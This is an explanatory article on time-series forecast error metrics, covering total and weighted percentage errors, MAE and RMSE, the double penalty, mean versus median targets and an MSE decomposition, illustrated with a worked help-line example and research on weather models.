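# Choosing error metrics for time-series forecasts: volume, exact timing, approximate timing and volatility

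## What an error metric compares, and an example with four forecasts

A time series is a list of values in time order, usually at equal intervals, such as the calls a help line receives each hour, the electricity a city uses, or the number of Twitter posts about a topic. Forecasting a time series means estimating the values that come next. Forecasts are usually judged with an error metric, a rule that compares the forecast with the actual values and returns one number, where lower is better. The many error metrics often rank the same forecasts differently because they measure different things.

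A point forecast is a single number for each future step. A forecaster could instead give a whole probability distribution (a 10% chance of more than 80 calls, and so on). A point forecast summarizes that distribution as one value, usually its mean or median (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022, *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*). The forecast origin is the last moment for which the forecaster has data, and the horizon is the stretch of future steps the forecast covers. An hourly forecast of one week has a horizon of 168 steps. In formulas, $y_t$ is the actual value at step $t$, $f_t$ is the forecast for that step, and $n$ is the number of steps.

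A week-long hourly forecast gives 168 pairs of numbers, and a metric reduces them to one number, losing most of the detail. Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, describe any single metric as one "projection" of the errors. Different sets of errors can therefore get similar scores. In *A Visualization for Comparative Analysis of Regression Models* (2026), one model always guesses too low and another always guesses too high, yet their average errors are similar because the average ignores the direction of each miss. A shopkeeper who ordered stock from these models would run short with the first and overstock with the second.

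*Error measures*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, gives a harder example in which demand alternates between 10 and 12 units for ten months. One forecast is 11 every month, which is right on average but wrong every month. The other alternates between 9.5 and 11.5, so it follows the swings but is half a unit low each month and 5 units short in total. The chapter says "we cannot answer" which forecast is better "in isolation", because that depends on which one leads to better decisions about stock.

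### Four things a forecast can get right

Error metrics can be grouped by the property of the series each one measures. Ng, Mubang and colleagues (2022), who compared simple methods for forecasting activity on Twitter and YouTube, sorted their metrics into four groups. Mubang and Hall (2022) used nearly the same grouping in *Simulating User-Level Twitter Activity with XGBoost and Probabilistic Hybrid Models*.

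Volume is the total over the horizon, whatever its distribution in time. Exact timing means the right value at the right step. Approximate timing is more lenient: the pattern has to be right, but its features may come somewhat early or late. Volatility is how much the series varies over the horizon, and the usual measure of it is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of the values from their own mean. (In finance the word usually refers to how much prices move, and forecasting that is a separate subject.)

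These categories overlap somewhat. Ng and colleagues compute sMAPE, a percentage error, hour by hour, and treat it as a measure of volume in one part of their paper and of exact timing in another. Both descriptions are fair, since a forecast with the right value in every hour must also have the right total, as well as the right approximate timing and volatility. A forecast can do well on one property and badly on another only if it contains errors, as forecasts in practice always do.

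### The example

Suppose a help line that is open eight hours a day receives 10, 10, 10, 70, 30, 10, 10 and 10 calls in successive hours. The total is 160 calls, a mean of 20 an hour. The standard deviation is also 20. Six of the hours are 10 below the mean, one is 10 above it and one is 50 above it, so the squared distances add up to 3,200. Dividing by eight gives 400, whose square root is 20. The busiest hour accounts for 2,500 of the 3,200.

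Before the line opened, four forecasters had each sent in a forecast for the day:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 160 |
| Flat | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 160 |
| Late | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 160 |
| Damped | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 120 |
| Early | 70 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 160 |

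Flat has the right total but is wrong in every hour. It is 10 calls too high in each of the six quiet hours and has no rush. Late has the right total and a rush of the right size and shape, but the rush comes one hour after the actual one. Damped has the rush in the correct hour and every quiet hour right, but its peak is 40 calls instead of 70, and its total is 40 calls too low. Early contains the same eight values as the actual day, so its total, peak size and spread are correct, but its rush comes three hours too soon, as the doors open.

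Suppose the help line pays an outside firm by the call, and the budget holder needs only the daily total. For that person, Flat, Late and Early are all perfect forecasts, and Damped is the only bad one.

Suppose a manager has to bring in extra staff for the peak hour. Damped is the only forecast that would have them there in hour 4, though there would be too few of them. Flat gives no reason to bring in anyone. Early would bring in plenty of people but might send them home before the peak. With Late, the result depends on how long the extra staff can stay. If they can come for only one hour, they arrive after the worst is over. If the manager can keep them for an hour before and after the forecast peak, Late is better than Damped because it brings in the right number of people in time. Two managers who both staff for the peak may therefore need different forecasts.

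A third person wants a realistic simulated day, perhaps to train new staff or to test the phone software. They hardly care whether the rush comes at hour 4 or hour 5. Late would suit them very well, and so would Early, unless calls never surge at opening time. Damped would be believable as a milder day than the real one. Flat would be unsuitable because it doesn't resemble any day the help line has had.

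Real users have similar needs. *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting* (2023) covers the BigDEAL Challenge 2022, an electricity-forecasting competition whose entrants had to submit the load for each of the 24 hours, the size of the daily peak, and the hour in which it would occur. A model that does well on one of these may do badly on another. *PeakFocus* (2026) compares nine models that forecast electricity load 336 steps ahead. One of them, Seq2Peak, came third on average squared error over the whole horizon but last at placing the peaks. It found 31% of them, while every other model found more than 60%. Its designers had built it for peak hours, but they focused on the size of the peaks.

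### Baselines

An error score means little unless it is compared with the score of a baseline, a simple method that the forecast should beat. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) treats testing against reasonable alternatives as a basic requirement of any evaluation. The simplest alternative is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value for every future step. For a series with a weekly pattern, the equivalent is the seasonal naive forecast. In the example from *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter on simple methods, the forecast for next Wednesday is last Wednesday's value.

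The shifted baseline forecasts the next eight open hours by repeating the last eight. Forecasters also call this method persistence, but some of them use that word for the naive forecast. If yesterday's rush at the help line had come in hour 5, with the same numbers, the shifted baseline for today would be exactly Late. Similarly, forecasting the long-run average for every hour gives Flat.

Baselines like these can be hard to beat. Hewamalage and colleagues give the extreme case of a random walk, where each value is the previous value plus unpredictable noise. No method can beat the naive forecast on such a series except by luck.

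Researchers disagree about forecasts like Flat. Ng and colleagues objected to ARIMA, a standard statistical method, partly because plots of its forecasts sometimes showed a smooth line that no real discussion on Twitter would follow. Hewamalage and colleagues warn against this kind of judgment. A constant forecast looks unrealistic, but it may still be the best possible, in the sense that it minimises the error given what the forecaster knew at the time. Both views seem right for different users. Ng and colleagues wanted, among other things, series that could stand in for real activity in simulations. Someone who only wants to be as close as possible on average doesn't need the line to look lifelike.

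### Scale

Some metrics give errors in the units of the series, such as calls or megawatts, and these errors can't be judged without knowing how large the series is. *Error measures* gives the example of an average error of 15 units, which is excellent if average demand is about 2,000 and poor if it is 30. The four help-line forecasts don't have this problem, since they are all for the same day. It appears when errors are averaged over many series, because the largest series dominates the average. A help line with a hundred times as many calls as another would have errors about a hundred times as large for forecasts of the same quality, so the smaller line would barely affect the average.

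Errors counted in posts can exaggerate differences in skill, as the data of Ng and colleagues show. On the discussion topics about Venezuela, ARIMA's typical hourly error was about 20,200 posts on Twitter and 128 on YouTube. As a share of the week's total, however, it missed by 36% on Twitter and 41% on YouTube.

One remedy is to express the error as a percentage of the actual values, but this works badly when those values are near zero. Another is to express it relative to the error of a baseline, most obviously by dividing each error by the baseline's error at the same step. But *Error measures* also covers series where many values are zero or barely move. On those series the baseline is occasionally almost exactly right, which makes the ratio extremely large. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* states formally that such ratios have an undefined mean and an infinite variance.

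The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) usually avoids this problem. It divides the forecast's average error by the average error that a naive method made over the series' own past, so one baseline forecast that happens to be very accurate has little effect on the score. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) uses MASE as its only error measure because it compares monthly series of very different sizes from the M4 forecasting competition.

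### Several dates, and only unseen data

The table above compares four forecasts of one day, not four methods. If the rush at this help line falls in hour 5 on most days, Late came from a good method that happened to miss on this day. We can't distinguish bad luck from a bad method using one day's score. Svetunkov (2025) adds in *Rolling Origin* that a single outlier or sudden jump in the level of the series can be enough to make a poor model look better than a more suitable one.

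The standard solution is to forecast from many origins, which forecasters call a rolling origin. The evaluator makes a forecast from one date, scores it, moves the origin forward, repeats this, and averages the scores. Hewamalage and colleagues add that a test with a fixed origin may cover only one phase of the year, such as the weeks before Christmas, and the result may not hold for the rest. A longer horizon gives more hours to score but helps little, because it mixes forecasts of very different difficulty. The next hour depends mostly on what has just happened, while the four-hundredth depends mostly on trend and season.

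This matters for the social-media results, because Ng and colleagues tested their weekly forecasts on a single week for each of three political contexts. They had 30 series in all, which helps, but series about the same crisis tend to jump together.

A method must also be scored on days it has not seen, which forecasters call out-of-sample testing. A flexible enough model can reproduce past data almost perfectly by memorising it, which shows nothing about how well it will forecast. Ng and colleagues split each context's data chronologically, as is usual: 52 days for fitting the methods, the next week for choosing their settings (the validation set), and the last week for the scores (the test set).

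It is easy to get wrong. Smoothing or rescaling the whole series before splitting it leaks information from the test days into the fitting. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which a model forecasts one day ahead using summary statistics for the whole of the current day. Nobody can run the model until those statistics are complete at midnight, so users who work from nine to five will first see the forecast on the morning of the day it covers.

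## Volume: the error in the total

The help line's budget holder pays by the call and needs only the day's total. The metric for that is the total percentage error. To compute it, add up the forecast over the whole horizon, add up the actual values, take the difference without its sign, and divide by the actual total:

$$\text{total percentage error} = 100 \times \frac{\left|\sum f_t - \sum y_t\right|}{\sum y_t}$$

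The Damped forecast totals 120 calls for a day that had 160, so it scores 40/160, or 25%. The Flat, Late and Early forecasts each total 160 and score 0%.

Ng and colleagues call this metric the absolute percentage error, or APE. The textbook chapter *Error measures* uses APE for the percentage error at a single time step, so anyone reading a table of APE scores has to check which metric it contains.

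### The sign, and a symmetric version

Leaving out the absolute value gives the signed version. Damped then scores −25%, and the minus sign means the budget holder's bill will be higher than forecast. The sign is only clear if everyone subtracts in the same order. Forecast minus actual makes an over-forecast positive, but statisticians often subtract the other way round. *Error measures* recommends forecast minus actual, but notes that an earlier chapter of the same book uses the reverse.

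The sign is most useful over many days, because it shows whether a method is biased, meaning that it tends to forecast too high or too low. Forecasters check for bias with a tracking signal, which is the running sum of the signed errors divided by their average size. The rule of thumb in *Error measures* is that a signal consistently outside ±4 is evidence of bias. A method whose totals are 40 calls short every day would reach −5 on the fifth day (a running sum of −200, divided by 40).

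When error is measured as a percentage of the actual total, an under-forecast can't score worse than 100%, but an over-forecast has no limit. The worst possible under-forecast, zero calls, scores 100%, while a forecast of ten times the actual total scores 900%. Armstrong and Collopy (1992) point out this asymmetry for errors at single steps in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, and the same arithmetic applies to totals.

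Mubang and Hall used a symmetric version to evaluate Volume-Audience-Match (VAM), their simulator of Twitter activity. It divides by the sum of both totals:

$$\text{S-APE} = 100 \times \frac{\left|\sum f_t - \sum y_t\right|}{\sum f_t + \sum y_t}$$

This can't go above 100%, and swapping the forecast and the actual values leaves it unchanged. For a day with 160 actual calls, the two versions compare like this:

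| Forecast total | Total percentage error | S-APE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 80 | 50% | 33% |
| 120 (Damped) | 25% | 14% |
| 200 | 25% | 11% |
| 320 | 100% | 33% |
| 1,600 | 900% | 82% |

S-APE is symmetric in the sense that forecasting half the true total and forecasting twice the true total give the same error. But a forecast 40 calls too low scores worse than one 40 calls too high.

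S-APE scores also look smaller than most readers would expect. The best version of VAM in Mubang (2022), *Social Media Time Series Forecasting and User-Level Activity Prediction*, averaged 26.9%. A single forecast with that score would be 74% too high or 42% too low.

The choice of version can change which forecast scores better. Ng and colleagues forecast a week of Twitter posts about the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor, a Chinese-backed infrastructure programme. The total percentage error was 271% for ARIMA and 76% for a Hawkes process, a model in which each post makes further posts more likely for a while. ARIMA must have forecast too many posts, about 3.7 times the real number, because no forecast can fall short by more than 100%. The published score has no sign, so the Hawkes process could have forecast 76% too many posts or 76% too few. If it forecast too few, its S-APE would be 61%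 and ARIMA's would be 57%, so ARIMA would score better.

The fixed range usefully puts scores for very different series on one scale. Mubang used this to find which series VAM handled badly. He took 1,134 series, each covering one day, and compared the top fifth on a given property with the rest. VAM's S-APE was much worse on series with a few tall spikes and on series that varied a lot relative to their mean. Whether a series was large or small made little difference.

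### Errors that cancel

Late scores 0% because its hourly errors (forecast minus actual) sum to zero: 0, 0, 0, −60, +40, +20, 0, 0. It would also score 0% with its eight values in any other order, or if it forecast all 160 calls for the last hour of the day.

Hourly errors cancel in real forecasts too. On the same Corridor posts, the shifted baseline, which replayed the previous week, missed the total by 0.64%, while the Hawkes process missed it by 76%. Yet the baseline's typical hourly error was larger, at about 1,055 posts against 767. Errors could also cancel between topics, because Ng and colleagues added up five topics before computing the score, so a forecast that was too high for one topic could offset one that was too low for another.

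Luck surely helped keep that error to 0.64%. On the Venezuelan topics, the same method missed the Twitter total by 68%. The test week included standoffs over the arrival of humanitarian aid, and nothing in the week before indicated how people would react to them.

Mubang and Hall found the same pattern more reliably, since they averaged over ten topics and fourteen days. Their persistence baseline, which repeated the previous 24 hours, had the worst hourly error of all 17 models they compared. But it predicted the total better than the other four baselines and five of the twelve versions of VAM. Luck alone can't explain this result over so many forecasts. Presumably the amount of discussion about a topic changes less from day to day than the hours at which people discuss it.

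### Adding up the errors before they can cancel

The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) looks almost identical on paper:

$$\text{WAPE} = 100 \times \frac{\sum \left|f_t - y_t\right|}{\sum y_t}$$

WAPE differs from the total error only in taking the absolute value before adding up the errors, so a miss of 60 in one direction can't offset a miss of 60 in the other. Late's hourly errors without their signs are 60, 40 and 20, which add up to 120. Its WAPE is therefore 120/160, or 75%, although its total error is 0%.

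| | Total percentage error | WAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0% | 75% |
| Late | 0% | 75% |
| Damped | 25% | 25% |
| Early | 0% | 100% |

Damped has the worst total error and the best WAPE. Its two scores are equal because both its errors are in the same direction, so they don't cancel. The total error can never be larger than the WAPE, and the gap between them measures how much the errors cancel.

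Early's WAPE of 100% is harsh. A forecast of zero calls in every hour would also get 100%, although Early has the right number of calls and a rush of the right size. WAPE measures exact timing, even though it is expressed as a percentage of the total, and it has the same weakness as other measures of exact timing when a peak is in the wrong place.

The metric is called "weighted" because it equals the average of the hourly percentage errors, with each hour weighted by its share of the day's calls. Late is off by 86% in hour 4 (70 of the 160 calls), 133% in hour 5 (30 calls) and 200% in hour 6 (10 calls), which again gives a weighted average of 75%. *Error measures* notes that the weights could also be, for example, a product's cost or profit margin.

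The metric has several names. *Error measures* calls it wMAPE. *Advantages of the MAD/Mean ratio over the MAPE* (Kolassa and Schütz, 2007) uses the name in its title, because the metric also equals the average absolute error divided by the average actual value (for Late, 15 calls over 20). The paper recommends it for products that sell rarely, because an ordinary percentage error can't be computed for an hour or a day with no sales. Hewamalage and colleagues also list a "normalised deviation", which has the same formula but pools every series in a data set, so the largest series count the most.

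A forecast can have a low WAPE and still get the total wrong. If a series is mostly quiet with occasional spikes, forecasting each hour's median minimises WAPE, but the sum of those medians is usually too low.

### The choice of period

The total percentage error is what WAPE becomes when the whole horizon is a single time step. Between the two lies every other way of cutting up the day. The next table adds up calls within blocks of one, two, four or eight hours, and then computes WAPE on the blocks:

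| | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Late | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Damped | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Early | 100% | 100% | 25% | 0% |

When neighbouring blocks merge, positive and negative errors can cancel, so scores fall or stay the same. Damped doesn't improve because its errors are all in one direction and don't cancel, however long the block is.

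Late's error depends on where the cuts fall as well as on the length of the blocks. Its row stays at 75% up to four hours because those cuts all include one between hours 4 and 5, and Late moves the rush across it. If the blocks were hours 1–2, 3–6 and 7–8, Late would score 0%.

The same thing happens with days and weeks. A method that is 40 calls too high on Monday and 40 too low on Tuesday has no error in its two-day total, even though each daily total is off by 40. Because the volume error depends on the period, an evaluator should report the period with it. The period should be the one over which someone spends the money or counts the calls.

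Ng and colleagues found that, with one-day forecasts, the shifted baseline predicted the total more accurately than ARIMA on 26 of 30 series (15 topics on each of two platforms). With one-week forecasts, ARIMA had the advantage on the total. This reversal can't be attributed to the longer total alone, because the methods also had to forecast further ahead without fresh data.

### Small totals and extreme days

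Dividing the error by the actual total causes problems when that total is small. One of the Corridor topics, on the treatment of Uighurs in Xinjiang, drew only 52 YouTube videos and comments in 66 days. That is five or six a week, so a weekly forecast that misses by two has an error of over 30%. At least 14 of the days had no videos or comments, and the percentage error for those days is undefined.

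WAPE has the same denominator and so the same problem. Hewamalage and colleagues say that an all-zero horizon is not that rare when the horizon is short and the series is mostly zeros. One proposed fix is to set a minimum for the denominator, but they are sceptical because a sensible minimum for a series that runs into the thousands is useless for one that stays between 0 and 1. When the totals are tiny, it is simpler to give the error in calls or posts.

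One very small total can distort an average over many days, even if no total is zero. Suppose the help line opens on a public holiday and gets 4 calls against a forecast of 160. That day's error is 3,900%. If the other 29 days of the month each had an error of 10%, the monthly average would be about 140%, which is far from the error on any of the 30 days. S-APE reduces the distortion because it gives the holiday an error of 95%.

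An unusually large total has the opposite effect, making the forecasts look nearly the same. If a fault brings 1,600 calls instead of 160, Flat, Late and Early are all off by 90% and Damped by 92.5%, even though that day was supposed to distinguish them.

### When the total is enough

A weekly budget needs only the week's total, provided that the cost of a call doesn't depend on when it comes. If calls at the peak need overtime staff, two weeks with the same total can cost different amounts, and the metric won't reflect that. The signed version is usually better for budgets, because running 10% over and 10% under rarely cause equal trouble.

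Ng and colleagues had another use in mind, identifying the topics that will become popular. This requires computing the error for each topic separately, because the total across all topics can be right when the forecast for every topic is wrong. Even these separate percentage errors don't show whether the forecast ranks the topics correctly. Suppose topic A will draw 10,000 posts and topic B 9,000. A forecast of 15,000 for A and 13,500 for B is 50% too high on both but still ranks A first. A forecast of 9,400 for A and 9,500 for B is off by about 6% on each but wrongly ranks B first.

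How often this matters depends on how close the topics are in volume. Over the whole period that Ng and colleagues studied, the busiest Corridor topic on Twitter, a border dispute between China and India, drew about 180,000 posts and the next busiest about 85,000. A forecast could be quite far off on both totals and still rank the two topics correctly.

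## Exact timing: RMSE and MAE

The manager who brings in extra staff for the help line's peak needs the right number of calls in the right hour, and a perfect daily total may be no help with that. The usual metrics for exact timing compare the forecast with the actual values hour by hour, so an error in one hour can't cancel an error in another. The two most common are the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean square error (RMSE):

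$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum \left|f_t - y_t\right| \qquad\qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum \left(f_t - y_t\right)^2}$$

MAE is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. RMSE is the square root of the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared errors. Taking the root puts the result back in calls. MSE ranks forecasts in the same order as RMSE and is easier to split into components, so much of the arithmetic below uses it.

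| | Hourly errors (forecast minus actual) | MAE | MSE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | +10, +10, +10, −50, −10, +10, +10, +10 | 15 | 400 | 20 |
| Late | 0, 0, 0, −60, +40, +20, 0, 0 | 15 | 700 | 26.5 |
| Damped | 0, 0, 0, −30, −10, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 125 | 11.2 |
| Early | +60, +20, 0, −60, −20, 0, 0, 0 | 20 | 1,000 | 31.6 |

Damped has by far the lowest RMSE and MAE of the four forecasts, although it is the only one with the wrong total. WAPE is MAE divided by the day's average, so the two metrics rank forecasts of the same day identically.

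MAE is the same for Flat and Late because both sets of absolute errors add up to 120 calls. Flat has seven errors of 10 and one of 50, while Late has errors of 60, 40 and 20. An error of 60 counts six times as much as an error of 10 in MAE, but 36 times as much once the errors are squared, so the squared errors add up to 5,600 for Late and 3,200 for Flat. In general, MSE equals the square of the MAE plus the variance of the absolute errors. MSE is therefore 225 + 175 = 400 for Flat and 225 + 475 = 700 for Late. Because variance is never negative, RMSE is never smaller than MAE, and the two are equal only when every error has the same size.

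Which weighting is better depends on how much worse a large miss is than a small one. If a shortfall of 60 calls is six times as bad as a shortfall of 10, MAE weights them correctly. If 10 extra callers just wait a little longer but 60 overload the line, RMSE's weighting is closer to correct.

An RMSE over several days also depends on when the evaluator takes the root. If two days have RMSEs of 10 and 30, averaging them gives 20, but averaging the squared errors first gives 500, whose root is 22.4. Published scores use both methods, and the second gives more weight to days with large errors.

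### The double penalty

Late's rush comes one hour after the real one. A forecast of 10 calls in every hour has no rush at all, but its MAE and RMSE are both better than Late's. It is wrong by 60 calls in hour 4 and 20 in hour 5, which gives an MAE of 10 and an RMSE of 22.4.

The reason is the double penalty. A forecast with the rush at the wrong time misses the real rush and also predicts one that doesn't happen. The real rush is 60 calls above the quiet level in its first hour and 20 in its second, so missing it adds 60² + 20² = 4,000 to the squared errors. Predicting the same rush during quiet hours adds another 4,000, for a total of 8,000. Early gets the full 8,000 because its rush doesn't overlap the real one. Late's rush overlaps it in hour 5, when the forecast is 60 calls above the quiet level and the real number is 20 above. This reduces Late's total by 2 × 60 × 20 = 2,400, to 5,600.

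The same thing happens with absolute errors. Leaving out the rush adds 80 calls to the total error, and forecasting a false rush adds another 80. Late's rush partly overlaps the real one, which reduces its total error from 160 calls to 120.

Once the forecast and actual rushes no longer overlap, the distance between them doesn't affect the RMSE or MAE. A forecast that puts the rush two hours too early gets the same score as one that puts it three hours too early, although the manager might be able to cope with only one of these errors.

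*Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) describes this problem in household electricity use, where a kettle or an oven makes a sharp peak. A flat forecast can have a lower absolute error than a more informative one that gets the peak's height and length right but places it half an hour early. One response is to use metrics that allow a shift in time, such as dynamic time warping.

A given delay adds more error when the peak is narrower. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) derives this for weather maps, where the displacement is in space. For small displacements, the squared error grows with the square of the ratio of displacement to feature width. A 50 km displacement adds 1,600 times as much squared error for a cluster of thunderstorms as for an equally strong wave that spans a good part of the globe. For the help line, a one-hour delay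 would add little error if calls rose and fell gently over the whole day.

### The mean and the median

All these scores are calculated once the day's outcome is known. The forecaster has to choose one number for each hour before the day starts, when a range of outcomes is still possible. Suppose an hour has a 40% chance of 70 calls and a 60% chance of 10.

| Forecast for the hour | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
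|---|---|---|
| 10 (the median) | 1,440 | 24 |
| 34 (the mean) | 864 | 28.8 |
| 70 | 2,160 | 36 |

Two forecasters with the same beliefs about the hour should send different forecasts if one is judged on squared error and the other on absolute error. The first should send 34 and the second 10. A metric's target is the summary of the forecaster's beliefs that minimises the metric's expected value, which is the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error.

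The mean minimizes expected squared error because that error equals the variance of the outcome plus $(f - \text{mean})^2$, where $f$ is the forecast. The forecaster can't change the variance, and the second term is zero when $f$ equals the mean. The median minimizes expected absolute error. Raising the forecast by one call adds one call of error if the actual value is at or below the forecast, and removes one if it is higher. Raising it therefore helps until the forecast reaches the median, where the chance of a higher value is no longer above one half.

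Neither forecast is realistic. The line will not get 34 calls, and a forecast of 10 leaves out a rush that has a 40% chance.

*Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer, 2023), a guide for actuaries, recommends choosing the target, such as the mean or median, before comparing models, and then choosing a metric that fits it. Otherwise, if one method produces means and another medians, a ranking by MAE will favour the medians even when both methods have learned equally much from the data.

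### Medians that don't add up

The choice of target matters a great deal when someone adds up the hourly forecasts. Suppose the forecaster knows that today's rush will consist of 70 calls and then 30, but not when it will start. Hours 3, 4 and 5 are equally likely, and every other hour will have 10 calls. Here are three forecasts for that day:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total | Expected MSE | Expected MAE |
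|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rush at hour 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 160 | 467 | 10 |
| Mean of each hour | 10 | 10 | 30 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 10 | 10 | 160 | 267 | 10 |
| Median of each hour | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 120 | 333 | 8.3 |

The forecaster knows the day will have 160 calls whenever the rush starts, yet the forecast with the lowest expected MAE adds up to 120. If the manager's hourly forecasts minimise MAE and the budget holder adds them up, the budget will be a quarter too small. Damped also totals 120, and a competent forecaster could have produced it by the same reasoning.

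The mean of a sum is always the sum of the means, but this doesn't generally hold for medians. In a series with occasional spikes, each hour's median is below its mean.

*Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) makes this point about sales forecasts, where companies often need the forecasts for the stores to add up to the forecast for the region. Its example has two series with the same skewed distribution, each with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678. The medians add up to 3.356, while the expected total is 4. Adding the medians doesn't give the median of the total either, which is 3.672 if the two series are independent, 3.420 if they tend to rise together, and 3.828 if one tends to rise when the other falls. The commentary concludes that squared error is the only common metric that suits forecasts which have to add up, unless the distributions are symmetric.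 It adds that a median may be fine for users who don't need their forecasts to add up.

The total clearly matters in insurance. Fissler and colleagues use about 82,000 workers' compensation claims, where a few very expensive injuries pull the mean far above the median. They model the mean, which insurers need to set prices, since premiums based on the median claim would be too low to pay for the expensive ones.

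### Splitting the squared error into three parts

Squared error has another useful property: the MSE splits exactly into a part for the mean, a part for the spread and a part for the correlation. Write $\bar f$ and $\bar y$ for the means of the forecast and the actual values, $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_y$ for their standard deviations, and $r$ for the correlation between them, which is 1 when the two rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. Then

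$$\text{MSE} = \underbrace{(\bar f - \bar y)^2}_{\text{mean}} + \underbrace{(\sigma_f - \sigma_y)^2}_{\text{spread}} + \underbrace{2\,\sigma_f\,\sigma_y\,(1 - r)}_{\text{correlation}}$$

To derive this, write each error as a difference between two deviations from the mean, plus the difference between the means:

$$f_t - y_t = \left[(f_t - \bar f) - (y_t - \bar y)\right] + (\bar f - \bar y)$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the hours eliminates the cross term, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The square of the bracket averages to $\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_y^2 - 2r\sigma_f\sigma_y$, since the average product of the deviations is $r\sigma_f\sigma_y$ by the definition of correlation. Subtracting and adding back $2\sigma_f\sigma_y$ gives the spread part and the correlation part. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) gives the same proof.

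For the four forecasts, the parts are:

| | Mean | Spread | Correlation | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Late | 0 | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| Damped | 25 | 100 | 0 | 125 |
| Early | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Flat's whole error comes from having no spread. Late and Early have the right mean and spread, so all their error comes from the correlation, which is 0.125 for Late and −0.25 for Early. Damped has a correlation of 1 because its ups and downs are exactly half the size of the real ones. This breakdown is much more informative than the four RMSEs alone and takes little extra computation.

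### Why damping improves the score

The parts are not independent, because the correlation part contains $\sigma_f$. A forecaster can reduce that part by making the forecast vary less, without improving its timing. *Decomposition of the Mean Squared Error and NSE Performance Criteria* explains how interactions of this kind cause problems in fitting models of rainfall and river flow.

The best amount of damping is easy to find. With the mean correct, the MSE is $\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_y^2 - 2r\sigma_f\sigma_y$. If $r$ is positive and stays fixed while $\sigma_f$ changes, this is smallest when

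$$\sigma_f = r\,\sigma_y$$

and its value there is $\sigma_y^2(1 - r^2)$. A forecast that has a correlation of 0.6 with reality should therefore vary only 60% as much as reality does. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive the same result for a single weather variable.

The rescaled version of Late with the lowest RMSE has a standard deviation of 0.125 × 20 = 2.5 calls. This nearly flat forecast has 18.75 calls in each quiet hour, 26.25 in hour 5 and 21.25 in hour 6. Its RMSE is about 19.8, compared with 26.5 for Late itself and 20 for Flat.

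How much a forecaster gains by damping depends on the correlation. In the next table, a score of 1 is the RMSE of a flat line at the correct mean:

| Correlation | Forecast with the real spread | Best damped forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| 0.125 (Late) | 1.32 | 0.99 |

When the series is very predictable, damping hardly matters. A forecast that varies as much as the actual series has a lower RMSE than a flat line only if its correlation with the series is above 0.5. Because correlations fall as forecasts reach further ahead, smooth forecasts have the largest advantage at long horizons.

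### Evidence from weather models

Machine-learning weather models are a good example of this. Training adjusts a model to minimize its loss, an error measure computed on past data. For many of these models, the loss is the squared error at points all over the globe, so the double penalty applies to storms forecast in the wrong place.

Garg and colleagues prove that the forecast with the smallest expected squared error lacks exactly the variation that the starting conditions don't determine. They also ran ten models from 30 starting dates. By day five, the seven models trained on squared error had lost fine detail, with less than half of the real variance at wavelengths of about 500 km. By day 15 this was true even at about 1,300 km. The three models trained on other losses kept their detail, and one of them, Atlas, had too much. In one passage, the paper describes the first-day forecasts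 of Pangu-Weather, one of the seven, as having too little fine variation, and in another as having too much.

Comparing finished models can't prove that the loss function causes them to lose extreme values, because the models also differ in design and training data. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments* (2026) found that the loss of extreme values varied by model and variable, and warns that its own comparisons have this limit.

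Subich and colleagues avoided the problem by retraining one model, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, with a different loss. They split the squared error into amplitude and correlation separately for each spatial scale, from waves that span the globe down to small ones. Then they changed the correlation part. In the notation used above, with equal means, their loss at each scale is

$$(\sigma_f - \sigma_y)^2 + 2\max(\sigma_f^2, \sigma_y^2)\,(1 - r)$$

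With this loss, shrinking the forecast's spread below the real spread no longer reduces the correlation part. If the help-line day is treated as a single scale for illustration, Late still scores 700, but the score of its best damped version rises from 394 to 1,006.

The retraining took about 26 days of computing on a single graphics processor. It improved the model's effective resolution, roughly the size of the smallest features it represents realistically, from 1,250 km to 160 km. This eightfold improvement is approximate because the two figures use different cut-offs. For the original model, 1,250 km is the scale at which five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the real variance. The retrained model never lost variance in the same way, so Subich and colleagues used the scale at which its longer forecasts began to have too much. Still, the forecasts clearly became sharper. The same extra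 training with ordinary squared error left them smooth, as did training with absolute error, although absolute error helped a little at medium scales.

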